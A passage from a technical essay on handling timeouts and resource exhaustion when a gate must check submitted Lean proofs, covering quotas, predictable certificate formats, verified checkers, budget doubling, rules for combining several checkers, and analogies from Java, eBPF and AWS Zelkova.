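The omission makes sense in a guide about whether to believe a proof, but it leaves an operator who follows the guide exactly with no protection against exhaustion. Knowing whether a proof is honest or malicious doesn't help either, because an honest one can occupy a worker for just as long.

According to Reservoir, a build inside Comparator's sandbox can write to the project's `.lake` directory, where Lean keeps its build output. A hostile build could therefore fill the disk without leaving the sandbox.

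### Isolation, quotas and separate queues

AXLE runs every request in its own process and blocks network access and file system writes. This isolation reduces throughput only slightly. On the 5,000 proofs, AXLE handled 2.09 requests a second, compared with 2.13 for Kimina Lean Server, which reuses long-running processes.

*Isabelle Pool Server* (Ren and Li, 2026) shows that reusing a process can leave memory in use even when every call has a time limit. The service keeps sessions of Isabelle, another proof assistant, ready for AI provers, and limits the time of every call because a single looping tactic would otherwise make a worker unavailable. In a test with 100 steps designed to loop, every step that did loop returned at its time limit, and other proofs ran at normal speed with up to seven loops running at once on eight workers. But a rewriting loop left a median of 1.2 GB of memory in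 use after 30 seconds and 7 GB after 120, and undoing the step didn't release it. A service can limit the memory of each process it reuses, or release the memory by ending the process after each check.

A gate should also refuse work it has no room for. On a server limited to 48 GB, Ren and Li's service started 27 sessions and refused the 28th with an explanation and a suggestion to retry in five seconds, while the existing sessions carried on. Accepting everything at once gains nothing. When Xin and colleagues doubled the number of simultaneous requests on an eight-processor machine from 8 to 16, throughput stayed the same and the median time rose from 1.05 to 4.68 seconds. If the gate limits clock time, such an overload can cause timeouts by itself, and the resubmitted proofs then add to the load.

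Quotas keep one submitter from using everyone's share. They should count processor time rather than the number of proofs, because a hundred normal proofs in the example take 17 minutes and a hundred slow ones take 100 hours. AXLE divides its queue fairly between customers, so a customer who sends many requests mostly waits behind their own. An operator also has to cap how many checks each submitter can run at once, since a fair queue doesn't free a worker that is already busy. These limits work only if submitters can't get around them by opening new accounts.

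Separate queues help even when nobody is misbehaving. Suppose the example gate first gives every proof one minute. A thousand submissions then take

$$990 \times 10 + 10 \times 60 = 10{,}500 \text{ seconds},$$

which three workers can just about handle in an hour. The ten proofs that time out go to a second queue with a one-hour limit. Clearing that queue as it fills takes ten more workers, but the operator can assign two and let the slow proofs wait. The other 990 submissions are unaffected, and the operator hasn't declared any slow proof invalid.

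### When a full queue weakens the check

As long as the gate accepts no proof when it runs out of resources, exhaustion threatens availability but not correctness. False proofs get through because of faults in a checker, such as the kernel bug described in a Lean Language Reference release note, which an attacker could exploit even when Comparator was used.

The danger with timeouts comes from how people respond to the delay. In October 2025, while Henrik Böving was developing Comparator, Rute (2025) asked in *FRO's new verifier* how slow the tool would be. Böving reported that a recent proof took 20 seconds on one core, which he considered fine for a final judge but not for training. Jannis Limperg, who later co-authored AXLE, explained that expensive graphics processors sit idle while a training run waits for verdicts, and asked for an option to trust Mathlib without rechecking it. Böving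 resisted adding a fast mode because people would no longer know what it meant for a proof to have passed the official tool.

AXLE's `verify_proof` assumes that the kernel has already checked every declaration, and at the median it is 99 times as fast as Comparator. The two tools agreed on all 938 requests that both decided, but Xin and colleagues say that someone can deliberately construct proofs that only the slower tools catch. Milikic and colleagues went further and replaced many of the checks with predictions, after finding that Lean took up about 40 percent of each training step.

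These are reasonable choices in training, where a wrong verdict only makes the reward less accurate and the developers can check the final proofs properly. At a gate there is no later check. If an operator switches to a weaker checker whenever the queue is long, an attacker can fill the queue with slow proofs and then submit a false one that the weaker checker accepts. Operators are most tempted to switch when delay is harmful and the person it harms can authorise an exception, for example when a hospital's software update is stuck behind a thousand other submissions.

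A fast checker can safely reduce the load if it runs before the strict one instead of replacing it. Of the 938 requests that both AXLE and Comparator decided, both rejected 880. If the operator had sent Comparator only the 58 that AXLE's `verify_proof` accepted, Comparator would have had about a sixteenth of the work, and every accepted proof would still have passed the full check.

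## Ways to make checking time predictable

Quotas and separate queues limit the damage from a slow proof, but the operator still learns how long a proof takes to check only by checking it. On the view that operators should know this time in advance, this is the problem to fix. Several techniques partly solve it, but most of them either move work from Lean's kernel to the submitter or require the operator to trust another program.

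### Recording every step

Metamath Zero is a proof system whose checker never searches. Carneiro (2019) sums up the design as "avoid search" and "don't repeat yourself". The proof file is a list of instructions that the checker carries out once, in order. A separate compiler, which nobody has to trust, writes the list from the proof author's source text.

When a proof relies on two expressions being equal by definition, the file lists every step needed to show that they are. Separate instructions unfold a name, compare the arguments when both sides apply the same function, and confirm that both sides are the same object in memory. The compiler has the checker build each expression only once, so testing for the same object takes a single step, however large the expression is. It can also save an equality and refer back to it later.

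To compare the forty-level trees `t40` and `u40`, the checker would unfold both names at each level, compare the left branches, and reuse the saved result for the right ones. This takes a few hundred instructions instead of a trillion comparisons. The compiler also fixes in advance whether to compare arguments or unfold first, the choice that makes Lean's checkers differ so much in speed.

Checking takes close to linear time, but not exactly. Each time a proof uses a theorem, the checker reads through that theorem's statement. If the proof has $n$ instructions and the longest statement has length $m$, then

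$$\text{work} \;\approx \sum_{\text{uses of a theorem}} \text{length of its statement} \;=\; O(mn).$$

Carneiro's worst case is a proof that applies a theorem thousands of times, where the theorem mentions a number written as thousands of nested successors. With 5,000 successors and 5,000 uses, the checker takes about 25 million steps on a file of perhaps 20,000 instructions. Carneiro considers such statements contrived, but an operator doesn't have to assume that nobody will submit one. The theorem's name appears in the file at every use, so a simple program can add up the theorem's length over all its uses before the check starts and refuse the file if the total is too large.

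The checker verified a translation of Metamath's main library, with over 34,000 proofs, in 195 milliseconds using less than 1 MB of memory. Carneiro admits that this isn't a fair comparison with other systems, because the compiler adds information and rearranges the proofs to make them fast to check. For a smaller library about arithmetic, compiling took 306 milliseconds and checking took 2, so the submitter's step took about 150 times as long as the operator's.

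The instructions require little new trust, since a bad one leads only to a rejection. The specification also requires the checker to stop on every input, though in 2019 Carneiro had not yet proved that it does. The format is still in use, and *Carnap Ten Years Later* (2026) describes a new checker for it that can run in a web browser.

The drawback is that proof files can be very large. Metamath Zero's conversions only unfold definitions, so an author can't leave a calculation to the checker, as they can with `rfl` in Lean. The file has to contain every step. For the Ackermann theorem, a record of the counting would need around $2^{65536}$ steps, which is too many to store.

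Less extreme proofs would grow too. The official Lean checker takes 14 seconds and about 84 billion instructions to check one 111 KB file. Suppose each recorded step takes four bytes and replaces a thousand of those instructions. The record would have 84 million steps and take up 336 MB, about 3,000 times the size of the original file. But the fastest checker takes a shorter route that needs only 1.2 milliseconds, and a record of that route would fit in about 29 KB. Submitters would have good reason to look for the shorter route, and a cap on file size would become a sensible limit on checking time.

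Breitner tried something related for Lean in the summer of 2026. He had Claude modify the nanoda checker so that it justified each step in a simple system of set theory. The modified checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but he abandoned it because it was too slow for practical use. Before applying a function to an argument, for example, it had to infer types and confirm that they matched, which an ordinary checker can skip at that point. Breitner calls this extra work the "certification tax". His checker had to find the steps as well as justify them, so the experiment is better evidence of how long it takes to produce a record than of how long it takes to read one.

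In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) raises an older objection to storing proofs at all, arguing that proof objects are unnecessary and a burden on memory. In Paulson's preferred design, the kernel provides the rules of inference as functions, and a program can create a theorem only by calling them, so the steps don't need to be stored. That works well for people writing their own proofs. At a gate, however, the operator would have to run the submitter's proof-building program, including any searching it does, and its running time is as hard to predict as that of a Lean build.

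### Type maps for Java code

Java's developers had a similar problem with untrusted code, and they solved most of it with a much smaller certificate. Before a Java virtual machine runs a compiled program, a verifier checks that the program never misuses a value, such as by treating a number as a memory address. The original verifier inferred the type of every variable at every instruction. Where two paths through the program met, it combined their types, repeating the analysis until the types stopped changing.

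In 2003, Andreas Gal, Christian Probst and Michael Franz showed that a correct program could make this analysis take excessively long. An attacker could use such programs to deny service to others. The weakness was in the algorithm, so fixing implementation bugs wouldn't remove it.

A loop of copies shows how the work can grow:

```
loop:
  x4 = x3
  x3 = x2
  x2 = x1
  x1 = x0
  goto loop
```

Suppose `x0` initially holds an integer object and the other variables hold strings. After one pass, `x1` may hold either, so the verifier records the more general type "object" for it. This type spreads to `x2` on the next pass, `x3` on the one after, and so on. With $k$ copies, the verifier needs about $k$ passes and processes about $k^2$ copies in total. A Java method can be up to 65,535 bytes long, enough for about 8,000 copies at eight bytes each, so the total is about 64 million. If the verifier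 also goes through its table of all 8,000 variables at each copy, it processes about 500 billion table entries.

The solution was to have the compiler include type maps, which list the types of the variables at each place where paths meet. For the loop above, the map would list `x1` to `x4` as objects. The verifier starts with these types at the top of the loop, goes through the body once, and checks that the types at the bottom fit the map. It rejects the program if the map is false, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The maps make the file slightly larger and add some work when the program is compiled.

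Checking time is now close to linear in the length of the code. It isn't strictly linear because a map that repeats the previous one can take up a single byte, while the verifier may still have to compare thousands of variables.

Java 6 introduced these maps in 2006, and Java 7 required them for files in its new format. Virtual machines still accepted older formats and checked them the old way, so an attacker could send a file in an old format. A Lean gate that introduced a predictable proof format would have the same problem until it stopped accepting ordinary proofs.

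Lean proofs could include similar hints, such as which side of an equality to unfold next. These would keep the checker from taking needlessly long routes, but it would still have to do any long calculation that has no shortcut.

### Six million modules

Splitting a proof into parts needs no new format. Each part gets its own time limit, and the operator can check many at once.

The largest example so far is a Lean proof that the Riemann hypothesis holds for every zero whose imaginary part is at most 100 million (height $10^8$). The library has over 6 million modules and 240 million lines, 66 million of them left after removing documentation and blank lines, according to the project's announcement, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mathstodon in November. The build took over 240,000 processor hours on Cirrus, a supercomputer at EPCC in Edinburgh.

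The average module therefore took

$$\frac{240{,}000 \times 60\ \text{min}}{6{,}000{,}000} = 2.4\ \text{minutes}.$$

This range contains about 248 million zeros, which works out to roughly 41 zeros per module and 3.5 seconds of processor time per zero. These times include elaboration, and the kernel's share may be much smaller.

An ordinary ten-minute limit on each check would probably have been enough for most of the modules, but it does little to limit the total time. Six million checks of up to ten minutes each can take a million hours, or 114 years on one processor. To bound the total, an operator also has to limit the number of parts to be checked.

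Splitting a proof into modules reduces how much must be rechecked after a timeout. In the full Riemann proof, about one module in 35,000 reached Lean4Lean's default step limit. At that rate, about 170 of the 6 million modules would stop early, and the operator could rerun only those. With a single file of the same size, the operator would have to restart the whole check unless the checker had saved its progress.

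The author usually has to do the work of splitting a proof, by finding intermediate statements that make each part small. An operator can't do this mechanically. If a declaration contains one huge comparison, the comparison can't be split until somebody supplies a lemma.

The operator also has to trust the record of which parts have passed. Carneiro notes that caching verification adds the caching process to the trusted part of the system. A gate that stored "accepted" for each module would need to tie that verdict to the exact content of the module and of everything it imports. Otherwise a submitter could change a definition after the check.

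Current tools for checking exports don't work this way yet. De Moura (2026) says in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that external checkers can't keep up with the largest Lean developments and need binary export files and incremental checking. One library had passed 50 million lines by October, and people in the Lean community were proposing libraries of over a billion. The export of the full Riemann proof takes 61.6 GB for 17 million lines. At the same ratio, the height-$10^8$ library's export would take about 870 GB.

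A better argument can reduce the work far more than splitting does. A week after the post about the height-$10^8$ library, the full proof covered every zero at any height with 175,187 modules, about one thirty-fourth as many as that library. Similarly, proving a formula for $A(4,2)$ by induction takes far less work than counting up to it.

### Running a proven checker as compiled code

Some proofs consist of thousands of routine steps found by a solver. Translating each step into a piece of Lean proof is safe, but the resulting proof quickly becomes too large. *PBLEAN* (Szeider, 2026) compares this method with reflection, which involves proving a checking program correct once and then running it on each certificate.

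The certificates concern pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are inequalities between whole-number combinations of variables that can only be 0 or 1. For example, suppose a solver knows that

$$x + y \ge 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad x + (1-y) \ge 1.$$

Adding these inequalities gives $2x + 1 \ge 2$, so $2x \ge 1$. Dividing by 2 and rounding up gives $x \ge 1$. A certificate lists steps like these, ending in a contradiction, which shows that no values satisfy all the constraints.

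With explicit proof terms, PBLean builds a Lean proof for every step, and the kernel checks the whole term. With reflection, it uses a function `check` that goes through the certificate and returns "true" if it reaches a contradiction. Szeider proved in Lean that whenever `check` returns "true", the constraints have no solution. Lean runs `check` as compiled machine code, and the kernel only has to apply this theorem to the result.

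Szeider tested both methods on a family of graph problems, with a 60-second limit for the explicit terms:

| Lines in the certificate | Explicit proof terms | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 1.15 s | 0.80 s |
| 66 | 2.31 s | 0.80 s |
| 233 | 19.9 s | 0.93 s |
| 554 | Timeout | 1.31 s |
| 9,808 | Timeout | 20.6 s |
| 62,924 | Timeout | 200 s |

When the certificate grows 3.5 times longer, from 66 to 233 lines, the explicit method becomes 8.6 times slower. Szeider also reports that explicit terms exhaust memory on problems with thousands of constraints, so allowing more time wouldn't be enough. This is the same size problem that recorded steps have, made worse by the way the terms accumulate.

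Reflection is more predictable because a single known program does the checking, and an operator can measure how its running time grows with the length of the certificate. The time isn't quite proportional to length. The longest certificate, at 62,924 lines, is 1.5 times the length of the second longest, at 43,214 lines, but takes 1.7 times as long to check.

In return, the operator has to trust Lean's compiler, a far larger program than the kernel. Szeider's checker also replaces the data structure in the proof with a faster array, and Lean doesn't verify that such a replacement behaves the same way.

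The greater difficulty for a gate is that the kernel can't repeat the compiled run. Lean represents the run's result as an axiom, a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. PBLean was developed for Lean 4.28, where all such results rely on one general axiom about the compiler. According to release notes in the Lean Language Reference, newer versions add a separate axiom for each computation. The export gives a checker only the assertion that `check` returned "true". A gate that permits that axiom relies on whatever happened on the machine that built the proof, which may have been running a stranger's code.

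The operator can avoid this by installing the proven checker and accepting only certificates from submitters. The operator then never compiles or runs the submitter's code. Each new kind of certificate needs its own checker and correctness proof, which in PBLean's case came to about 2,500 lines of Lean. The operator also has to run the checker, which took up to 200 seconds in the table.

Other approaches require trusting less code. A related tool, CakePB, uses a verified compiler, but it returns a verdict rather than a theorem that other Lean proofs can use. An author can instead have Lean's kernel evaluate the checking function, as the Riemann proof did with `decide +kernel`. That removes the compiler from the trusted code but brings back the slow evaluation.

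### A simpler logic and a verified checker

Lean's developers made large changes to its checkers in 2026, mostly to prevent false proofs. In July, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. The disproof exploited a bug in how the kernel handled nested inductive types, such as a tree whose nodes each contain a list of trees (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

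The Kernel Logic Renovation is a plan to simplify the logic that checkers have to implement. Breitner says its purpose is to make checkers easier to write. Arthur Adjedj, who is carrying out the plan, is also working on simpler kernels, whose specifications should be easier to validate.

The changes may also affect whether a check ends. On 3 December 2026, theHigherGeometer (2026) reported, adding "I think!", that Lean's latest nightly build has a decidable, transitive algorithm for definitional equality. If a transitive checker accepts $a = b$ and $b = c$, it also accepts $a = c$. A year earlier, Vaishnav (2025) wrote in slides that Lean's checker "does not (and cannot) implement transitivity".

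Decidable means the algorithm always reaches an answer. The undecidability result concerns Lean's earlier rules, so there is no contradiction if the new rules differ. A difference in the rules would also fit with the November nightly build accepting the two files on which the current release seems to loop. If the report is right, an operator could stop worrying about checks that never end.

Checks that take too long would remain, since the Ackermann theorem involves a very long count and not an endless loop.

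Con-leche, the checker that accepted the full Riemann proof in just over three minutes, also came out of this work. Claude wrote both the checker and its correctness proof in Lean, under Breitner's close supervision. That proof shows that every collection of definitions and proofs that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. If the set theory itself is consistent, con-leche can't accept a proof of "False", because "False" has no proof in such a model.

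The theorem covers con-leche's checking algorithm but not the compiler and runtime that turn it into a working program. To reduce the risk from bugs there, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust version, con-ron, and to produce a proof, with the verification tool Aeneas, that con-ron follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would have to affect both versions for a false proof to pass both.

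None of this bounds con-leche's running time. The theorem covers only files that con-leche accepts, so it would still hold for a version that declined every file or ran forever. The evidence on speed comes from measurements on Mathlib, where De Moura reports that con-leche executes 0.69 times as many instructions as the official kernel and finishes in about 100 seconds with eight threads. Operators can use these figures to choose a time limit for ordinary mathematics without requiring extra work from submitters, but the figures don't bound the checking time for a proof designed to be slow.

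Bounding the checking time would require a different kind of theorem, perhaps that con-leche stops within a number of steps calculated from the file and a budget that the submitter declares. Lean4Lean's step limit is a crude version of such a bound.

### Proofs that somebody else ran the check

Succinct cryptographic proof systems can move nearly all the work to the submitter, who runs a program and produces a short certificate of the result. Anyone can verify the certificate in far less time than the run took. If the program is a Lean checker, the certificate shows that the checker accepted the proof, so the operator doesn't have to run the checker.

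The Ackermann theorem with `rfl` would then be harmless to the gate, because the submitter would have to finish the check to obtain a certificate, and nobody can do that. The same applies to terms that reduce to themselves. The operator's checking time depends on the proof system and hardly at all on the Lean proof, so a limit of a few seconds could be safe for every submission.

Argument Computer is developing a system called Ix to produce such certificates for Lean. The obstacle is the submitter's cost, because producing a certificate takes much more computation than an ordinary run. Suppose the system can handle a million processor instructions per second. A ten-second check, at the Arena's six billion instructions per second, would take

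$$\frac{10 \times 6 \times 10^9}{10^6} = 60{,}000\ \text{seconds},$$

or almost 17 hours. Mathlib, at about 12 trillion instructions, would take 140 days. Submitters could divide the work among many machines, and a checker designed for the purpose might need fewer steps. A faster checker would save money here as well, since the submitter pays for every instruction.

The operator would have to trust the cryptography, the program that verifies certificates, and the translation of the Lean checker into a form the system can handle. The certificate must also identify the exact theorem, the permitted axioms and the version of the checker. If that version has a soundness bug, a valid certificate can accompany a false theorem.

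## What refusing, rerunning and second checkers cost

A gate that accepts ordinary Lean proofs will keep hitting timeouts. With a single checker, refusing slow proofs or rerunning them makes no difference to how many false proofs the gate accepts. With two or more checkers, the operator's rule can let false proofs in if it allows the gate to accept a proof before every checker has reached a verdict.

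### The four cases

| | The check finishes | The check reaches its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Valid proof | The gate opens | The gate stays shut, and the author waits, rewrites the proof or gives up |
| Invalid proof | The gate stays shut | The gate stays shut, and the operator has paid for an unfinished check |

Only one of these cases opens the gate. Let $A(B)$ be the set of submissions that the checker accepts within a budget $B$. A check that ends in acceptance after 20 seconds would end the same way if it had an hour, so a larger budget can only add to the set:

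$$A(B) \subseteq A(B') \subseteq A(\infty) \qquad \text{for } B \le B'.$$

Here $A(\infty)$ is everything the checker would accept with unlimited resources. If the checker is sound, $A(\infty)$ contains no proof of a false statement, so neither does $A(B)$ for any budget $B$. Even if the checker has a bug, a smaller budget can't make it accept a false proof that it would reject with a larger one. But a smaller budget offers little protection, because an attacker who knows how to fool the checker will probably find a quick way to do it.

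The argument depends on the run ending when it reaches the limit. A checker could instead abandon one comparison, treat the two expressions as different and continue. It might then give a different verdict than it would with more time, most likely by wrongly rejecting a correct proof.

A larger budget therefore only moves proofs from the right-hand column to the left, and everything that still doesn't finish runs longer.

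### Doubling the budget

An operator who doesn't know how long a proof needs can start with one second, and if that isn't enough, start again with two seconds, then four, and so on. Suppose the proof needs $t$ seconds, with $t > 1$, and the first sufficient budget is $2^k$. The earlier runs used up their whole budgets and the last one stops after $t$ seconds, so the total is

$$(1 + 2 + \dots + 2^{k-1}) + t \;=\; 2^k - 1 + t \;<\; 3t,$$

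because the budget before the last one was too small, which means that $2^{k-1} < t$. A proof that needs 128 seconds costs 255 in total, about twice its own time. One that needs 129 seconds just misses a budget and costs 384, almost three times its own time.

A single long run would use less computing time, since it would stop after $t$ seconds anyway, but doubling lets short proofs finish before long ones. A single worker might receive ten submissions, of which the first never ends and the other nine need a second each. With one long run each and a limit of 4,096 seconds, the nine wait for over an hour. With doubling, all nine finish within ten seconds. *Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (2023) uses the same idea to choose between algorithms whose running times are unknown, doing as many runs as possible with a low time limit before any with a higher one.

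The bound of $3t$ doesn't limit the running time of a proof that never finishes, because $t$ is infinite. Doubling without a cap would rerun the Ackermann theorem's `rfl` proof forever. If the operator caps the budget at 4,096 seconds, they give up after 8,191 seconds in total, or about two and a quarter hours. In general, an endless proof runs for a total of about twice the cap.

Rerunning a check with the same limit can help only if the limit is measured in clock time and the machine was busy the first time, or if the operator has switched to another checker.

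### Choosing the cap

Once a check has run for $t$ seconds without a verdict, the time already spent is gone, and what matters is the chance that the next stretch will bring an acceptance. Let $v$ be the value of an accepted proof, $c$ the cost of a second of checking, and $h(t)$ the rate per second at which checks that have lasted this long end in acceptance. It pays to continue as long as

$$v \cdot h(t) > c.$$

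An operator can estimate $h(t)$ from past checks if the records include some runs well beyond the usual limit. For example, Milikic and colleagues reran 870 training attempts with a limit of 600 seconds and recovered 463 valid proofs. The reruns took at most $870 \times 600 = 522{,}000$ seconds, or at most 19 minutes per recovered proof. At five cents per processor-hour, with one processor per check, each recovered proof would cost less than two cents.

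The next extension looks much worse, because running the 73 unresolved attempts for an hour each could take 73 hours. If only one of them were valid, that proof would have cost \$3.65. A developer with thousands of other training examples wouldn't pay this, but a hospital waiting for a software update would gladly pay it and could justify a far higher cap.

Value can also fall while people wait. *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (2022) treats this as uncertainty about when the result will stop being useful. If that moment is equally likely to come at any time in the next ten hours, an answer after three hours has a 70 percent chance of being in time, so it has 70 percent of its original value. In general, with a latest possible deadline $\kappa_0$, the value falls in a straight line:

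$$u(t) = 1 - \frac{t}{\kappa_0} \quad \text{for } t < \kappa_0, \qquad u(t) = 0 \text{ afterwards}.$$

The operator can therefore limit the value lost to a cap. If a share $1 - F(\kappa)$ of checks reach the cap $\kappa$, the loss is at most $u(\kappa)\,(1 - F(\kappa))$ per submission, because an answer that arrives later is worth no more than $u(\kappa)$. For example, if 6 percent of checks reach the cap and an answer at that point has half its original value, the loss is at most 3 percent. The real loss is smaller, because some of those proofs are invalid and others would never finish. *Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* proves a bound of this kind and shows that capped runs are enough to estimate both quantities.

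All of this relies on future submissions resembling past ones. Someone who wants to exhaust the gate's resources can make every proof run past the cap, so records from honest submitters can't be used to estimate how many resources an attack would consume.

### When one checker finishes and another doesn't

Comparator requires every checker it runs to accept a proof, so a false proof would have to pass all of them. According to Reservoir, running nanoda alongside the official kernel weakens what the operator has to assume, from "the Lean kernel is correct" to "the Lean kernel or nanoda is correct".

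A more lenient rule opens the gate if at least one checker accepts and none rejects. It seems reasonable, since a timeout isn't evidence of a fault. The two rules differ in only one situation:

| First checker | Second checker | All must accept | One accepts, none rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | Open | Open |
| Accepts | Rejects | Shut | Shut |
| Accepts | Times out | Shut | **Open** |
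| Rejects | Times out | Shut | Shut |
| Times out | Times out | Shut | Shut |

In the third row, the lenient rule uses the verdict of whichever checker finished. A submitter who can choose which checker times out can therefore have the proof judged only by the other.

Files from Lean Kernel Arena would be enough to do this to a gate that combined the official checker with nanoclo. An operator might well add nanoclo because it checks Mathlib four times as fast as the official checker. But nanoclo wrongly accepts two invalid files, including a 25 KB test called `rec-rule-proof-irrel`, which the official checker rejects. The valid file `proj-applied-struct` takes the official checker 14 seconds and nanoclo about 3 milliseconds.

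An attacker could put the contents of both into one export, with the slow part first. With a ten-second limit, the official checker would time out before reaching the invalid part, nanoclo would accept everything, and under the lenient rule the gate would open. This attack needs no new bug, but it assumes that the official checker works through the file in order, and nobody seems to have tried it.

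The same thing can happen without an attacker. On an invalid 40 KB test called `nested-rec-rule-nfields`, the checker written in TeX runs out of time and nanoclo-fortran accepts the file. Under the lenient rule, this pair would let the file through, though no sensible operator would rely on that pair.

A gate that requires every checker to accept a proof is safe if at least one checker is correct. Under the lenient rule, the gate is safe only if every checker that might end up deciding alone is correct, so adding a checker can make the gate weaker.

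If a gate requires two checkers to accept a proof, and one times out on 2 percent of valid proofs and the other on 3 percent, the gate fails to accept between 3 and 5 percent of valid proofs, depending on how many time out on both. Each decision takes as long as the slower checker, or as long as both combined if they run one after the other.

Requiring several checkers to accept a proof doesn't fully replace choosing those checkers carefully. Six of the Arena's 36 checkers, including nanoclo, nanoclo-fortran, lazylean and vow-lean-kernel, accept an invalid 32 KB file called `rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested`. Another 28 reject it and two decline. An operator who had picked three of the six that accept it would have seen all three accept an invalid proof.

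When one checker times out, the gate should still require as many acceptances as before. The operator can rerun that checker with a larger budget, up to the cap. If it still gives no verdict, another checker can take its place, provided the operator chose the substitute before seeing the submission and it doesn't share a codebase with a checker that has already accepted. If the gate requires two acceptances from a list of three checkers, and no rejections, an attacker has to fool two checkers and stall the third. That is easier than fooling two particular checkers, because the attacker can pick the weakest pair, but much harder than fooling one.

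Some checkers shouldn't have a substitute. If the operator includes con-leche because of its soundness proof, an acceptance from an ordinary checker doesn't provide the same assurance, so the gate should wait for con-leche or refuse.

For the check of the Riemann proof, Sutherland published a Comparator configuration that names "the checkers that can process this proof", which leaves out the bundled ones that had declined it. This was a judgement call, but a defensible one, because several other checkers remained, Sutherland listed the declined runs with their reasons, and a newer version of con-leche accepted the proof the same day. A gate that dropped undecided checkers automatically would apply the lenient rule.

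A third rule is to accept the first verdict. Amazon Web Services (AWS) does this in Zelkova, a tool that checks whether access policies, the rules for who may use data in the cloud, have a desired property. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes how Zelkova runs several SMT solvers in parallel and returns the first answer. These solvers are programs that work out whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once. The solver Z3 was fastest in about 96 percent of a million checks whose constraints could all hold. AWS's own Z3Automata was fastest in only 525, but these were often cases that the other two solvers would never have finished.

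This rule loses the fewest answers to timeouts, and the wait is only as long as the fastest solver takes. But every solver has to be right whenever it answers first, so the rule suits a portfolio of trusted solvers better than a gate whose submitters may be looking for the weakest solver.

### Decisions that can't wait

Refusing a proof is safe only if what happens next is safe. Nothing happens when a checker refuses a proof in a mathematics paper, but a machine that is already moving keeps moving after a refusal.

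Consider a driverless car that may carry out a manoeuvre only with a checked proof that it is safe. The car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle 60 metres away, and it can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 5} = 40 \text{ metres}.$$

The planning software submits a plan to steer around the obstacle, and the gate allows half a second for the proof, during which the car covers 10 metres. If the check times out, 50 metres are left. If the check on a second plan also times out, 40 metres are left and the car has to brake at once. If the software tried a third plan and that check timed out too, the car would start braking at 30 metres and hit the obstacle at 10 metres per second, even though the gate had correctly refused an unproven manoeuvre each time.

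The gate therefore needs a rule about when it may start a check. With distance $d$ to the obstacle and a time limit $L$, it should start only if the fallback will still work when the limit runs out:

$$d - vL \;\ge\; \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

The condition holds at 60 and 50 metres but fails at 40, so the car brakes without starting another check. The engineers also need to have proved in advance that braking works, because a fallback that has to pass the same gate could time out as well. The time limit is part of the safety argument here, and it has to be in clock time. A heartbeat limit would be more reproducible, but it could take longer to reach on a busy processor, and the car would keep moving during that time.

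Sometimes no single fallback is safe in every situation. Braking is usually right for a car, but not when it is on a level crossing with a train approaching. The gate needs a safe action for every state it lets the car get into, so it has to keep the car out of states that have none. Without this, refusing on a timeout may be as dangerous as accepting.

While the proof for a software update is pending, the old version keeps running. This is a good fallback if the update adds a feature, but a poor one if it fixes a security hole that attackers are already using. The operator can prepare for urgent fixes, for example by proving beforehand that the system is safe with the affected function switched off.

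### Linux: refuse and let the author rework it

Linux has run a gate of this general kind for years. Its eBPF mechanism lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, to filter network traffic or monitor performance. Before such a program runs, a verifier in the kernel explores the paths through it and looks for unsafe memory access or endless loops. (Linux's kernel has nothing to do with Lean's.)

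The eBPF verifier counts an instruction every time it examines it, so an instruction that lies on several paths can be counted several times. Twenty yes-or-no branches in a row can produce about a million paths, although the verifier can skip a path that an earlier one already covers. The verifier rejects any program whose count exceeds a limit. According to eBPF Docs, the limit was 128,000 until version 5.2 of Linux and has been 1 million since.

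In *bpf*, the message that accompanied the change, Starovoitov (2019) derived the new limit from measurements. After some speed improvements, a typical machine could examine a million instructions in a tenth of a second, whereas specially crafted programs had previously taken several seconds. Because the developers made the checker faster before raising the limit, the worst case improved even though the gate admitted more programs.

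The verifier has several other limits, and the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A* states that the only way to find out whether a program will pass is to try to load it. But the kernel developers promise that later versions will accept every program that earlier versions accepted. Lean has no such guarantee about checking time.

Refusals have created a lot of work for developers. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 changes that developers of three eBPF projects had made to satisfy the verifier. In every case, the original program was already safe. The verifier had rejected some programs for exceeding a limit and others because its checks were faulty or overly cautious. The developers of BMC, a cache that speeds up a popular data store, had to split their code into seven programs to stay within the limits. The 72 cases don't include developers who gave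 up trying to satisfy the verifier.

One remedy is to let a program's author supply a proof when the verifier can't find one. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two blocks of data into an 800-byte buffer. The first takes up $n$ bytes, and the second starts at byte $n$ and is at most $800 - n$ bytes long, so it always fits. The verifier records the start and the length separately, each as a number between 0 and 800, so it concludes that the second block might end at byte 1,600 and refuses the program. A 33-step, 852-byte proof corrects this by showing that the two numbers always add up to 800.

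Cai and colleagues built a verified checker for such proofs, with one budget for work and one for memory. Both budgets are proportional to the size of the input, and the checker subtracts from them before every step whose work or memory use depends on the input. If a budget runs out, the checker rejects the proof, which they say "sacrifices precision, never safety". None of their 1,891 test proofs exhausted either budget, and removing the counters made the ten largest only 2 percent faster to check. The limits therefore have almost no effect on ordinary proofs, though the tests covered only proofs that a solver had produced in a restricted format, not arbitrary Lean.

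They found the serious problems in the unverified checker that theirs would replace. It had 13 bugs, and they could forge a 13-step proof that it accepted for any program. They also ran both checkers on 64 million altered proofs and compared the results. An operator can run a second checker this way outside the gate, where its timeouts don't delay anyone.

Refusing an eBPF program is usually safe because the kernel runs without it, but this is less clear if the program is a firewall.

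### Amazon: an unknown answer counts as the dangerous one

Zelkova returns "unknown" when its solvers run out of time, according to Backes and colleagues, and the calling service must then handle that result. One such service, Block Public Access, protects storage containers from accidental exposure to the whole internet. If the analysis times out, the service treats the container as public and blocks access.

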